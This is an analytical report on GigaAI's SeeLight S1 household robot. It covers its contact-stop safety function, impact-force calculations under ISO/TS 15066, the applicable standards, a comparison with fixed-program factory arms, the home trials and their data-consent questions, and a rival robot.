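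Contact is the more likely meaning, because compliant control makes an arm yield to an outside force, and a child standing a metre away exerts none. Most of the reports also support this reading, but they contain too much material copied from one another for their number to be strong evidence.

It is also unclear whether the function applies only to children and pets. A force sensor can't distinguish a toddler from a chair leg, so a robot that relied on one would presumably stop at any unexpected contact. A robot that stopped only for children and pets would need cameras and a program to recognise them, and it would fail to stop whenever the program misclassified a child under a blanket as bedding.

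Neither Shen and Du nor Chen and Liu mention anyone testing the function, so the public evidence for it consists of the company's statements.

### How a robot can detect a touch

The most specific description of the S1's safety sensors is humanoid.guide's phrase "built-in sensors". GigaAI has not said publicly whether the robot measures force in its joints, has a touch-sensitive surface or has a bumper on its base. By contrast, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *AI 智能雙臂操作平台*, which describes a two-armed robot, specifies torque sensors in the joints for safe work near people.

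A torque sensor measures the twisting force at a joint. The robot's computer also calculates the torque that the joint should need to move the arm and its load, and the difference between the two is a sign of contact:

$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{model}}$$

If a child pushes with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, at a point half a metre from the shoulder joint, $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is 10 newton-metres. The same push five centimetres from the joint produces only 1 newton-metre. A half-kilogram mug held 60 centimetres from the joint adds about 3 newton-metres, which could register as contact with a person if the program doesn't account for the mug's weight. Raising the threshold above 3 newton-metres would prevent that false alarm, but the robot would then miss the push near the shoulder.

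A cheaper way to detect contact is to measure motor current, which rises when something resists the motor. However, the motor also draws current to overcome friction in the gearbox, which can hide a light touch. A pressure-sensitive skin avoids this by measuring contact where it happens. AlFayad, Sleiman and colleagues argue in *Humanoid Robotics* that sensors spread over the whole body let a robot detect unintended contact earlier and soften its response faster. But the skin has to cover every surface that could hit someone, and it has to survive steam, cooking oil and wet laundry.

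The sensors in the arms would not help if the base rolled onto a cat's tail, so the base needs its own bumper, a distance sensor near the floor, or software that detects extra resistance at the wheels.

Household work makes it harder to detect contact with a child or pet because the robot's tasks involve touching things. Clothes normally resist when the robot pushes them into a washing machine, so the program has to distinguish a stiff pair of jeans from a child's hand. It could allow more force inside the drum than outside it, but that might injure a child whose hand is in the drum.

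### Compliant control

A conventional position controller pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches its target. A compliant controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target:

$$F = K(x_d - x) + D(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x})$$

$F$ is the force the arm applies, $x_d$ is the target position, and $x$ is the actual position. A dot over a symbol means speed. $K$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and $D$ is the strength of the damper, which stops the arm from bouncing.

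Suppose a child's shoulder blocks the robot's arm while its target position keeps moving at 0.25 metres per second. GigaBrain-0.7 needs at least 0.221 seconds to compute a new movement, and in that time the target gets 5.5 centimetres ahead of the arm. With the stiffness $K$ at 200 newtons per metre and the damping $D$ at 30 newton-seconds per metre, the arm pushes with about 19 newtons. At 5,000 newtons per metre, the stiffness alone would produce 276 newtons, if the motors are strong enough.

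With the same soft spring, however, a one-kilogram load would pull the arm nearly five centimetres below its target unless the program allowed for the weight. A soft arm also struggles to press a microwave button or pull a sheet tight. Developers therefore usually vary the stiffness with the task, so the robot may be stiff when a child gets in the way.

The hardware can partly soften a collision. AlFayad and colleagues describe series elastic actuators, which have a physical spring between the motor and the limb. The spring absorbs energy immediately, without computer control, and its compression can be used to measure the force. They also recommend light materials, because a lighter limb hits less hard. GigaAI has not published whether the S1 has springs in its joints.

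An arm that freezes may lock in place instead of giving way when somebody pushes it, as a compliant arm would. The S1 could, for example, yield at first and then stop, but the reports describe only the stop.

### Slowing down before contact

If the S1 does react to an encounter, it needs to detect people early enough to stop in time. Industrial robots that share a space with workers often do this by slowing as a person approaches and stopping at a minimum distance. A simplified version of the calculation is

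$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the time the robot takes to react, $t_s$ is the time it takes to stop, and $d_s$ is the distance it covers while stopping. $C$ is a margin for measurement errors and for a hand reaching forward.

Industrial safety calculations usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. For a robot that moves at 0.25 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.2, the minimum distance from a person is then about 53 centimetres, not counting the safety margin. For a child running at 3 metres per second, it is about 95 centimetres. Many hallways are barely wider than that, so a robot that kept strictly to this minimum would stop almost every time somebody walked past.

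Nearly all of the distance comes from the person's movement, so driving the robot more slowly would hardly reduce it. A quicker reaction would reduce it a lot.

Cameras can also miss people. AlFayad and colleagues note that vision is unreliable when something blocks the view, the lighting changes or the camera has a poor angle. During the S1's chores, a bedsheet held up between its two arms can hide a toddler behind it, and a cat under the dining table may be out of view until the base starts to move. A careful designer would therefore want the robot to stop on contact, even if it also slows down for people it detects.

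### How hard would the arm hit?

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for industrial robots working beside people, gives a simple way to estimate the force of a collision. It treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

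$F$ is the peak force, $v$ is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet, and $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass $\mu$ depends on their effective masses, $m_R$ for the robot and $m_H$ for the body part. Under the specification, $m_R$ is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole load, so an arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts carrying a 1-kilogram pan has an effective mass of 5 kilograms.

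The specification gives an adult's forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, or 40,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass of this arm and the forearm is $5 \times 2 / 7 \approx 1.43$ kilograms, so if the arm hits the forearm at 0.25 metres per second, the peak force is $0.25 \times \sqrt{1.43 \times 40{,}000} \approx 60$ N.

These are not S1 figures, since the weight and speed of its arms are unpublished.

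The table shows the results of the same calculation for other parts of an adult's body, again with a 5-kilogram effective mass, alongside the specification's limits. The clamping limit applies when the body part can't move away, and the brief-impact limit applies when it can.

| Adult body part | Force at 0.25 m/s | Force at 1 m/s | Limit, clamping | Limit, brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 60 N | 239 N | 160 N | 320 N |
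| Hand or finger | 50 N | 200 N | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 83 N | 333 N | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 105 N | 419 N | 65 N | None given |

At the lower speed, the arm stays well within the limits for the forearm, hand and chest. But even this slow impact exceeds the only limit given for the face, and under the specification, designers are to prevent contact with the head wherever practicable. That is hard in a home with small children, because kitchen worktops are usually about 90 centimetres high, and an arm working at the edge of one is level with the head of a typical three-year-old.

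Force is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the force. Making the arm lighter helps less. Even an infinitely heavy arm would hit the free forearm with only 71 N, because the forearm would move away. If a wall held the forearm in place, the same 5-kilogram arm would hit it with 112 N, not counting any further push from the motors.

In this model, the force on the forearm peaks about 9 milliseconds after the first touch. A robot that took 50 milliseconds to detect the contact and brake would stop after that peak, and one that waited for GigaBrain-0.7's next movement would stop far too late. Stopping on contact mainly prevents later harm, such as the arm pinning the child against a cupboard.

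Padding acts sooner and needs no sensor or program. Foam with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre would reduce the peak force on the forearm from 60 to about 27 newtons.

Contact area matters as well as force, because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. If a chipped plate in the gripper touched the forearm over a tenth of a square centimetre, 60 N would produce a pressure of 600 N/cm², which is above the specification's limit of about 360 N/cm² for a brief impact on the forearm muscle.

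### The limits don't cover children or pets

ISO/TS 15066 applies to industrial workplaces, and its pressure limits come from pain tests on 100 healthy adults. It sets no limits for children or animals. In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's content into ISO 10218-2, the revised standard for industrial robot systems, but that standard excludes consumer products.

Scaling the adult values down is risky. If a toddler's forearm had an effective mass of half a kilogram and the same stiffness as an adult's, the peak force would fall from 60 to 34 N, because the lighter arm would move away more easily. But the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a smaller force may hurt a toddler, or that a toddler may fall over when an adult would only step back.

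A developer can measure the impact directly by driving the robot into a device that has force and pressure sensors and a spring as stiff as the relevant body part. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes such methods, again for industrial robots. GigaAI could use the same equipment with softer springs and stricter limits, but it would have to justify the limits itself.

### What can still go wrong after the robot stops

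Stopping suddenly is safer for a wheeled robot than for a walking one. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced, so cutting their power could make it fall on the child. The S1's wheeled base should stay upright unless it brakes very sharply while the robot is holding a heavy load high.

The arms are more complicated because they can fall if the robot cuts the power to its motors and has no brakes. If brakes lock the joints, the arms stay up but keep pressing on anything caught between them. The robot could instead keep its motors on and hold its position, but this avoids both problems only if the program controlling the force still works.

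Trapping is the clearest case where stopping isn't enough. A gripper that has closed on a finger has to open, and an arm pressing a child against a worktop has to back away or go limp. Backing away can be dangerous if somebody is standing behind the arm. Industrial standards require a way to move a robot's joints without motor power, so that people can free someone who is trapped. A parent would need to be able to do this quickly and without training.

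GigaAI has not said publicly whether the S1 has an emergency-stop button or a release for its arms. A November 2026 commentary in the People's Daily Overseas Edition argues that home companion robots should keep a one-touch shutdown and let a person take over.

Some of the objects in GigaAI's videos stay dangerous when the robot stops. A child can run into a knife the robot is holding, and the blade can cut even if the robot stays within its force limits. If the robot stops while frying eggs, it may leave a hot pan over the edge of the stove with the burner on. If it stopped for a passing cat while nobody was home, this could start a fire.

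If the robot is carrying something, an immediate stop can spill it. Ye Yun told Science and Technology Daily, in *具身智能机器人走进千家万户，难在哪儿* (2026), that a robot handing over a full glass of water has to know how tightly to hold it, move smoothly and let go only when the other person has a grip. If the arm brakes from 0.25 metres per second to zero in a twentieth of a second, the water's surface tends towards a tilt of 27 degrees, enough to spill a full glass. Braking over half a second reduces the tilt to 3 degrees, but the arm travels about six centimetres while it slows down. The abrupt stop is clearly better if the robot is carrying cold water, but it may not be if the robot is holding boiling soup above a child's head.

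The best response depends on what the robot is doing. If it is cooking and a child is two metres away, it could put down the knife, turn off the burner and then stop. This takes several seconds, so the robot must detect the child long before contact. A robot that reacts only to touch would therefore be a poor choice for cooking, even if it reacted every time.

The robot also has to determine when to start again. Ye Yun claims that the S1 keeps working through disruption, which is a concern because a toddler pulling on its arm is both a disruption and a safety problem. If the robot resumes as soon as the pulling stops, the toddler may still be within reach. Waiting for an adult would be safer, but if a dog interrupts the robot while the family is out, little of the housework may get done.

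### How reliable the stop would have to be

According to 人民日报海外版, old people, children and pets can enter a home robot's working area at any time, so a stop function may have to work many times a day. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, told Xinhua in *走向实用，具身智能机器人还要闯几关？* (2026) that a 99 per cent success rate still means one failure in a hundred. At that rate, if someone touched the robot unexpectedly five times a day, it would fail to stop about once every 20 days.

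Protective functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Designers usually achieve this with simple, duplicated circuits that check each other. Twenty trials couldn't demonstrate the same reliability for a neural network with billions of parameters. The S1's stop should therefore work independently of the GigaBrain model and be able to override it, but GigaAI hasn't described how the two are connected.

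### Which standards apply

The closest international standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots. Its "mobile servant robot" category fits a machine that moves around a home and handles objects. The standard covers hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and mistaken decisions by the robot, and it includes the safety of domestic animals where appropriate. But it has no table of permissible contact forces for children or pets, so manufacturers have to assess those risks themselves. ISO's revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots.

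ISO's work on humanoids has limited relevance to the S1. The planned ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The S1 is a household robot, and if its base stays upright without power, it doesn't need to balance actively either.

China has adopted ISO 13482 as GB/T 36530 and ISO/TS 15066 as GB/T 36008. The "T" means both are recommended standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry also published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework mostly lists the standards the country needs, and doesn't set a limit on how hard a robot's arm may hit a child.

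It is also unclear how consistent individual robots are. Jiao Jichao, a vice-president of the robot maker UBTECH, told Xinhua that the industry lacks unified manufacturing and testing standards. A successful collision test on one robot would be less reassuring if the next one had a looser joint or a less sensitive torque sensor.

Certification is possible under the existing rules. In 2014, Panasonic obtained an ISO 13482 certificate for Resyone, a care bed that turns into a wheelchair. GigaAI has published no certificate, contact-force measurement or stopping time for the S1. Its August 2026 text on 中华网 lists the safety of old people and children among the things that make homes difficult for robots, but doesn't mention a sensor, a standard or a test.

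## The same chores given to a fixed-program factory robot

GigaAI contrasts the S1 with machines that repeat a stored program. The conventional factory arm is the clearest example, and it would do some household jobs faster and more reliably than the S1 if nothing in the home ever moved.

An engineer typically programs this kind of robot by steering the arm to each position with a handheld controller and saving the joint angles. The program lists the positions in order, along with speeds and commands such as closing the gripper. As the arm moves, the robot's computer compares each joint's measured angle with the intended one hundreds of times a second and corrects the difference. It gets this feedback only from the joints and has no information about the part the arm is meant to pick up, so a fixture, such as a tray with a recess shaped like the part, has to hold each part where the engineer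 expects it.

Manufacturers usually describe an arm's precision by its repeatability. Under ISO 9283, the international standard for measuring it, a tester sends the arm to the same position 30 times and records where it stops. The repeatability is

$$RP = \bar{l} + 3S_l$$

Here $\bar{l}$ is the average distance of the stopping points from their centre, and $S_l$ is the standard deviation of those distances. If the average is 0.02 millimetres and the standard deviation is 0.01, the repeatability is 0.05 millimetres, which is typical of a small industrial arm. The formula doesn't include the part's position, so an arm with good repeatability can still consistently miss a misplaced part.

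### Picking up a towel

Suppose the job is to pick up a rolled hand towel from a counter. The towel is 7 centimetres thick and the gripper opens to 10 centimetres, leaving 1.5 centimetres on each side. The program moves the arm above the towel, lowers it, closes the gripper and lifts. A factory arm could do this in two or three seconds, whereas the S1 took an estimated half a minute per step in the June demonstration. But an arm this fast would normally work behind a fence, and it would have to move much more slowly in a kitchen with children.

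If somebody moves the towel sideways by one centimetre, the arm still picks it up. At five centimetres, one jaw comes down on top of the towel. At ten, both jaws come down beside it and close on air. Without a sensor in the gripper, the arm still moves to the cupboard and opens its empty gripper there. With one, the program can stop or try again, but trying again at the same position would fail too.

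The usual remedy is a camera above the counter and some new code. The program finds the towel in the image and calculates where to grip:

$$g = t + R(\theta)\,d$$

Here $g$ is the gripping point, $t$ is the towel's centre, and $d$ is the offset from $t$ to $g$, which the engineer measures once. $R(\theta)$ rotates that offset by the angle $\theta$ through which the towel has turned. If the towel slides 10 centimetres without turning, the gripping point moves by the same amount. If the arm grips the towel 15 centimetres from its centre and the towel also turns by 30 degrees, the gripping point moves by a further 7.8 centimetres, so a program that corrected only for the slide would still fail.

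This works only for changes the engineer planned for. The program may fail to find a white towel on a white counter, and a towel in a heap has no single angle from which to calculate a grip.

### Whether a learned policy follows the towel

In principle, a VLA can reach for the towel in its new position without any new code. Recent tests show that it often doesn't.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models in simulation by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. In most cases, the learned models made the same mistake a fixed-program robot would make.

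The researchers found that π0.5 could locate the moved object but usually reached for the old place. The instruction affects the model's movements by two routes. One goes through the image and connects the object's name to its current position. The other goes directly from the words to the movement, and directs movement towards the place where the object was during training. π0.5 never reached the moved object when the researchers blocked the image route, but reached it in 64 of 200 attempts when they blocked the direct route, up from 29. Both figures use a stricter count than the one above. In a further test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining.

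A robot that moves to a memorised position and one that locates the object by sight both reach it when it is in its usual place. A demonstration in a flat where the robot has practised can therefore completely hide a reliance on memorised positions. A visitor could check the S1 by moving the towel 10 centimetres and putting a sponge in its old place.

*Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) has the closest match to the towel example, a test in which an object was moved by 5 or 10 centimetres. None of the four small policies succeeded more than 3 times in 20 at 5 centimetres, and none succeeded at all at 10. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) had already described the same behaviour in older models, whose grippers went to the memorised location even when the object had moved only slightly.

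Other results are more favourable. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 84.6 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies seven conditions, including lighting, camera position and object layout. But a model can have a high average over the seven conditions and still do poorly on one of them. In the same paper, changes in layout alone cut another model's success rate by 21 percentage points, to 67.3 per cent.

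The S1 is more likely to cope with a moved towel if its trainers put the towel in many places, because a 10-centimetre shift would then be familiar. GigaAI hasn't said how much the trainers varied the positions. In GigaBrain-0.7, the part that generates movement also has direct access to the instruction, so it could learn the same shortcut as π0.5. Ye and colleagues don't report success rates for objects moved by a known distance.

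### Speed, predictability and verification

Even when a learned policy finds the towel, it is slower and harder to predict than the stored program. It is slower partly because a model that imitates teleoperators also tends to imitate their pace. GigaBrain-0.7 can respond to identical images with different movements, and its success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at a similar one. After task-specific training, H01 pushed the button of the requested colour every time but picked up a spoon of the requested colour in only 56.3 per cent of attempts.

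Irrelevant objects can also cause failures. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) added one object unrelated to the task and moved it around the workspace. The five policies they tested failed in 15 to 58 per cent of attempts, and the failures clustered when the object was in particular areas. A household robot could therefore fail to pick up a towel because of where somebody left the soap. Extra demonstrations with the object in the worst areas cut the overall failure rate by 40 to 85 per cent, but the developer first had to find those areas.

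That search is slow. An and colleagues divide the workspace into an $N \times N$ grid and run the task $K$ times with the object in each square, which takes $N^2K$ runs. A 10 by 10 grid with ten runs per square needs 1,000 runs, or more than eight hours at half a minute per run. If two irrelevant objects can move independently, the same method needs 100,000 runs, or about 35 days without a break. The results would apply to one task in one setting, and a model update could make them outdated.

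A stored program is much easier to verify. The engineer can check every position for collisions, run the program slowly once, and expect later runs to follow the same path to within a fraction of a millimetre. The parts can still vary, but the engineer can measure them separately.

Factories need this reliability because they repeat each job often. An arm that picks up a part every five seconds makes 5,760 picks in an eight-hour shift, so a 99 per cent success rate would mean about 58 failures. At the same rate, a household robot that picks up ten towels a day might fail once every ten days. A learned policy is therefore easier to tolerate at home, provided the failures are harmless.

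### Factory robots are not all fixed-program robots

Reports differ on which machines GigaAI is contrasting with the S1. Gizmochina paraphrases Ye Yun as saying that traditional factory robots usually follow fixed instructions, while the S1 plans its own actions. China Daily compares the S1 with "conventional devices that rely on fixed programs", which could include household appliances such as washing machines. eWeek extends the contrast to "industrial humanoids".

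Ye Yun's version is a fair description of most factory robots. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed, single-purpose machines built for precise work such as assembly, inspection and sorting. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total, but it makes about 556,000 industrial robots a year, or 43 times as many.

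But a robot can be fixed in place without having a fixed program. Many arms bolted to a factory floor use cameras to find parts on a conveyor or in a bin, and could adjust to the moved towel if an engineer had prepared them for it. Compared with these arms, the S1 would do a wider range of tasks and need less programming for each one.

eWeek's version is the weakest, because factory humanoids are among the robots on which companies are trying out learned models. The Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed a team of its A2-W robots, which have two arms and a wheeled base like the S1, moving more than 800 boxes per shift in a factory, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). The robots reportedly completed two full shifts during a three-hour broadcast, so it is unclear how long a shift was or how fast they worked.

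MERICS quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTECH as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". UBTECH sells these robots, so its founder is unlikely to have understated their efficiency, though MERICS doesn't specify the tasks or how UBTECH measured efficiency. MERICS also describes most deployments as small trials of limited tasks.

GigaAI tests GigaBrain-0.7 on factory work. The Maker H01 robot takes a workpiece from a parts bin, carries it to an assembly station, fits a bearing and returns the finished piece. Two smaller robots from the PiPER family insert a mechanical link into a tight mounting and thread a cable tie through its locking head.

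| Task | After task-specific training | After learning from recorded attempts | After human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a bearing, H01 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Installing a link, PiPER | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Fastening a cable tie, PiPER-X | 0% | 40% | 100% |

A conventional machine could probably fit bearings faster, but it would need equipment to present every part in the right position. The learned model could save a factory the cost of that equipment, especially if the product changes often. However, GigaAI ran far too few trials to show that H01 could complete a shift of thousands of bearings.

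Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei Centre told China Daily that homes differ greatly from industrial settings with "fixed workflows". Factories also have predictable lighting and fixed routes, whereas a cup at home may be in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). In the same article, UBS Securities analyst Wang Feili expects industrial uses of humanoids to expand first, over the next three to five years.

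A home can also be made more like a factory. Swancor, a materials company that makes household robots, is working with a furniture company on "robot-ready homes", whose furniture and smart controls make objects easier for robots to find and handle. If a hook always held the towel in the same place, as a factory fixture holds a part, even a fixed-program arm could pick up the towel.

### Dancing robots and Moravec's paradox

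Zhu Zheng also told Shen and Du that humanoids dancing and doing flips on stage depend mainly on their "cerebellum", named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. Household work depends on the "brain", Zhu said, because the robot has to understand its surroundings and plan.

A dance is easier to prepare for because the choreography is known in advance and the robot doesn't have to find or handle anything. Developers can let a simulated robot practise the routine millions of times, rewarding it for following the choreography and staying upright. The result still isn't a fixed program like the factory arm's, because a legged robot that replayed stored joint angles without correcting its balance would soon fall over.

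MERICS supports Zhu's distinction, warning that humanoids in videos of dancing and kickboxing are usually preprogrammed or under remote control. But the same doubt applies to videos of housework, including GigaAI's. Companies are also shifting their demonstrations from dancing to housework. In July 2026, Fourier Intelligence presented a system that lets its GR-3 humanoid fetch objects in response to spoken requests, according to Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots Swap Dance Moves for Household Chores*.

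Zhu's comparison also understates how difficult the movements in housework are. In GigaAI's factory tests, human corrections helped most with inserting the link and threading the cable tie, which are difficult because they require precise movement and contact. Hanging a shirt or cracking an egg is probably hard for similar reasons, even if the robot understands the request.

Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, relates these difficulties to Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at tasks such as board games more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that evolution had refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how complex they are. In examples that Shen and Du take from the Chinese magazine Vista, Li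 says Go and mathematics can be easier for AI than grasping objects or folding clothes.

The fixed-program arm largely avoids the paradox because an engineer has already located the towel and chosen the grip. The S1 has to do both each time, so a chore that looks trivial can be harder for a robot than precise factory work.

| | Fixed-program arm | Factory humanoid with a learned model | SeeLight S1 |
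|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fixtures hold parts in known positions | Structured workplace, mostly in small trials | Homes, where people move things every day |
| Source of instructions | Positions and commands stored by an engineer | A worded task, with movements learned from recordings | A spoken request, with movements learned from recordings |
| Response to change | Misses a moved object unless an engineer adds a camera and code | Can adjust, but may reach for the old position | GigaAI says it adapts, but has published no measurements |
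| Evidence of reliability | Standard repeatability tests and long use in production | Short trials, and about half a person's efficiency according to UBTECH's founder | A demonstration in one flat, with no published success rates |

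## Trials in homes since the unveiling

GigaAI began testing the S1 in a Wuhan apartment complex at the end of May 2026, but it is unclear how many of the robots now work in occupied homes. The company doesn't appear to have published any results from the trials.

### From staff housing to family homes

According to reports in May, GigaAI planned to put 100 robots into housing for high-tech employees from the end of that month and to provide them to families in the first half of 2027.

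The first stage began on time, at least on a small scale. 房, 龙 and colleagues (2026) report in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* that testing started on 31 May in Guanggu zhi Yu, an apartment complex for skilled workers. They say the robot can sort and fold clothes, put away tableware, tidy the kitchen and carry things from one room to another. The last task is relevant to GigaAI's claims about home layouts, but they give no success rate for it. They also don't say whether anyone lived in the flats, and the article's photographs of the robot came from GigaAI.

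The date for trials in family homes changed in early June. Shen and Du quote Zhu Zheng as saying real households would join in the third quarter of 2026, and China Daily gives the same date. The news agency AFP says "this autumn". But in the Straits Times article *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, Lim (2026) puts the home trials in the following year. Lim's article came out on the same day as China Daily's but cites GigaAI's May announcement, so it probably repeats the original plan.

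The two dates could also refer to different groups, with residents of the complex going first and other families following in 2027. This is less likely, because Lim and Zhu describe similar participants, including households with old people and children. GigaAI seems to have brought one programme forward by between three months and a year.

The number of robots is less certain. Shen and Du wrote on 7 June that the first 100 "have entered household testing", yet the same article says real households would join only in the third quarter. A day later, China Daily described the 100 robots as a plan. 智东西 reported on 15 June that GigaAI had won an order for about a hundred robots for homes, so the figure is probably the size of the order or the programme, not the number of robots at work. The accounts of the model apartment in June mention only two robots.

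In a text on 中华网 dated 25 August, GigaAI says the S1 has entered Guanggu zhi Yu and started work "in real homes". It also calls SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes, but gives no number of robots or households. The text may be an old one that GigaAI published late, so it may not describe the situation in August. It reports a recent visit to the furniture chain Red Star Macalline, and *红星美凯龙×国内首个世界模型“独角兽”极佳视界，共探具身智能家居生活解决方案* (2026) dates what appears to be the same visit to 24 June.

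The third quarter ended on 30 September. It is unclear whether the family trial had begun by then, or whether it has begun since.

### SeeLight S2 and GigaBrain-1

GigaAI planned two upgrades for the same quarter, a new robot called the SeeLight S2 and a new control model called GigaBrain-1. There is no clear sign that either has appeared.

Zhu told Shen and Du that the S2 would have better algorithms, as well as the smaller base, longer battery life and wider working range that the team had set as targets in June. If those targets apply to the S2, its battery would last 13.6 hours instead of eight. Its base would be about 37 per cent narrower if the height stayed the same, or 26 per cent narrower if it shrank equally in every direction. The narrower base could determine whether the robot can turn round in a cramped bathroom.

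The August text mentions only the S1, and the September agreement to run GigaBrain on D-Robotics chips also listed the S1. GigaAI may be late with the S2. In June, it described the S2 in 中华网's *极佳视界再获10亿B2轮融资持续领跑世界模型驱动的物理AGI* (2026) as part of a future S2 and S3 series that might achieve a breakthrough in consumer robots.

*China’s first home service humanoid robot released in Wuhan* reported that GigaBrain-1 was supposed to improve data analysis, generalisation across tasks and precision of movement in the home. On 19 August GigaAI announced GigaBrain-0.7 instead. The version number suggests that this was an intermediate step and GigaBrain-1 is still to come, although the company could have renamed the model.

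GigaBrain-0.7 delivered part of what GigaAI had promised. It beat the company's earlier models on GigaAI's own tests but still usually failed at unfamiliar tasks on Maker H01. Ye and colleagues don't report a trial in an occupied home.

The release also came with better video evidence than the S1's launch. 网易's *极佳视界发布GigaBrain-0.7，开源第一！颠覆性首创System-3+双塔体系* (2026) describes a video of more than ten complex tasks, filmed in a single take of over 20 minutes. A single take rules out splicing together the best moments, but GigaAI could still have filmed several takes and released the best one.

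In its June text, GigaAI expects the largest advance to come later, with GigaBrain-3. The company compares that advance to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. By that forecast, the S1's present model is at least two major versions short of the general ability a household robot needs.

### Who takes part

The trial is free, and more than 2,000 people had asked to join by early June, according to China Daily. That is about 20 applicants per place if each applicant is from a different household and each robot goes to one home.

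Zhu says the company will choose participants on the principle of "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures". Lim reports that families with old people, children or pets will get priority. This would make the trial harder and more informative than one in the homes of adults who live alone. It would also put the robot near the people and animals most at risk if its stop function fails, and no outsider has publicly tested that function.

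Some applicants want things that the S1 hasn't been shown doing. One couple, both 75, hoped a robot would cook, clean, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them. Missing a medicine reminder could matter more than dropping a shirt, so GigaAI would need to tell such participants clearly which jobs they can't rely on the robot for.

The company has promised guidance and a way to give feedback, but it has not said whether an engineer will be present. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that robots currently need supervision by people who can trigger an emergency stop. An engineer can supervise an S1 during a three-hour visit, but if the robot stays with a family for weeks, the family will probably have to supervise it most of the time.

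A trial on this scale could produce far better evidence than anything GigaAI has published about the S1. If 100 robots each attempted three chores a day for 90 days, that would be 27,000 attempts, compared with 10 to 20 trials per task in the company's laboratory tests. GigaAI would need to report the results home by home, because the average could be high even if the robot hardly worked in a few flats.

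### What the robots record, and on what consent

Ye Yun told China Daily that GigaAI will collect data while the robot works, with users' informed consent. Ye said the company will use it "solely for product research and optimization", to check functions, find faults and upgrade the robot. That wording is broad enough to include training future GigaBrain models.

The public statements leave out most of what a family would need to know before agreeing, including whether the robot records sound, whether it records between chores, where the recordings go, who can watch them and how long GigaAI keeps them. They also don't explain what happens if a participant withdraws after a model has been trained on the recordings. Visitors are a further problem because they haven't signed anything.

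Fang and colleagues compare letting such a robot into a home to accepting a data-collection terminal that is online 24 hours a day. Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told them that the solution is to run the model on the robot itself, so that the data never leave the home. Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied AI centre in Shenzhen, similarly proposes in the overseas edition of People's Daily that the robot process images locally where possible and collect only what a task requires, and that the manufacturer protect the data with encryption, access controls and audits.

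These proposals conflict with one purpose of the trial. A robot can work without sending images out of the flat, but GigaAI can't train its next model on recordings it never receives. The company could compromise by uploading only failed attempts, blurring faces first, or letting the family review each recording. It has not announced any of these measures. The August text says only that GigaAI strictly follows the laws on data security and personal information.

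The recordings would be valuable to GigaAI as training data. Its June text lists the S1 among its data-collection hardware and sets a target of one million hours of training data by the end of 2026. If 100 robots worked four hours a day for 90 days, they would record 36,000 hours, nearly as much as the whole collection used to train GigaBrain-0.7. Footage of participants' homes is therefore part of what GigaAI gets in return for the free robot.

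### The Quanta X1 Pro in Lim's flat

A rival robot, the Quanta X1 Pro from the Shenzhen company X Square Robot, has already worked in ordinary homes with reporters watching. It is about 1.6 metres tall and has a wheeled base, two arms and pincer-like grippers, much like the S1. Since March 2026 it has accompanied human cleaners in Shenzhen and Beijing through the household services platform 58.com. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan (about $22), the same as a visit without the robot.

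Lim booked the S1 in Shenzhen around the start of June. It came with an engineer, who watched it throughout, and a housekeeper. The robot scanned the living room, chose its own jobs and did most of them without help.

| Job | What the robot did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the flat | Got stuck at the raised threshold | Engineer helped it in |
| Dining chairs | Pushed two into place | None |
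| Shoes | Put two pairs on the rack, after dropping one | None |
| Laundry | Folded and stacked four garments | Housekeeper folded the rest |
| Litter on tables | Took two items to the bin, in two trips | None |
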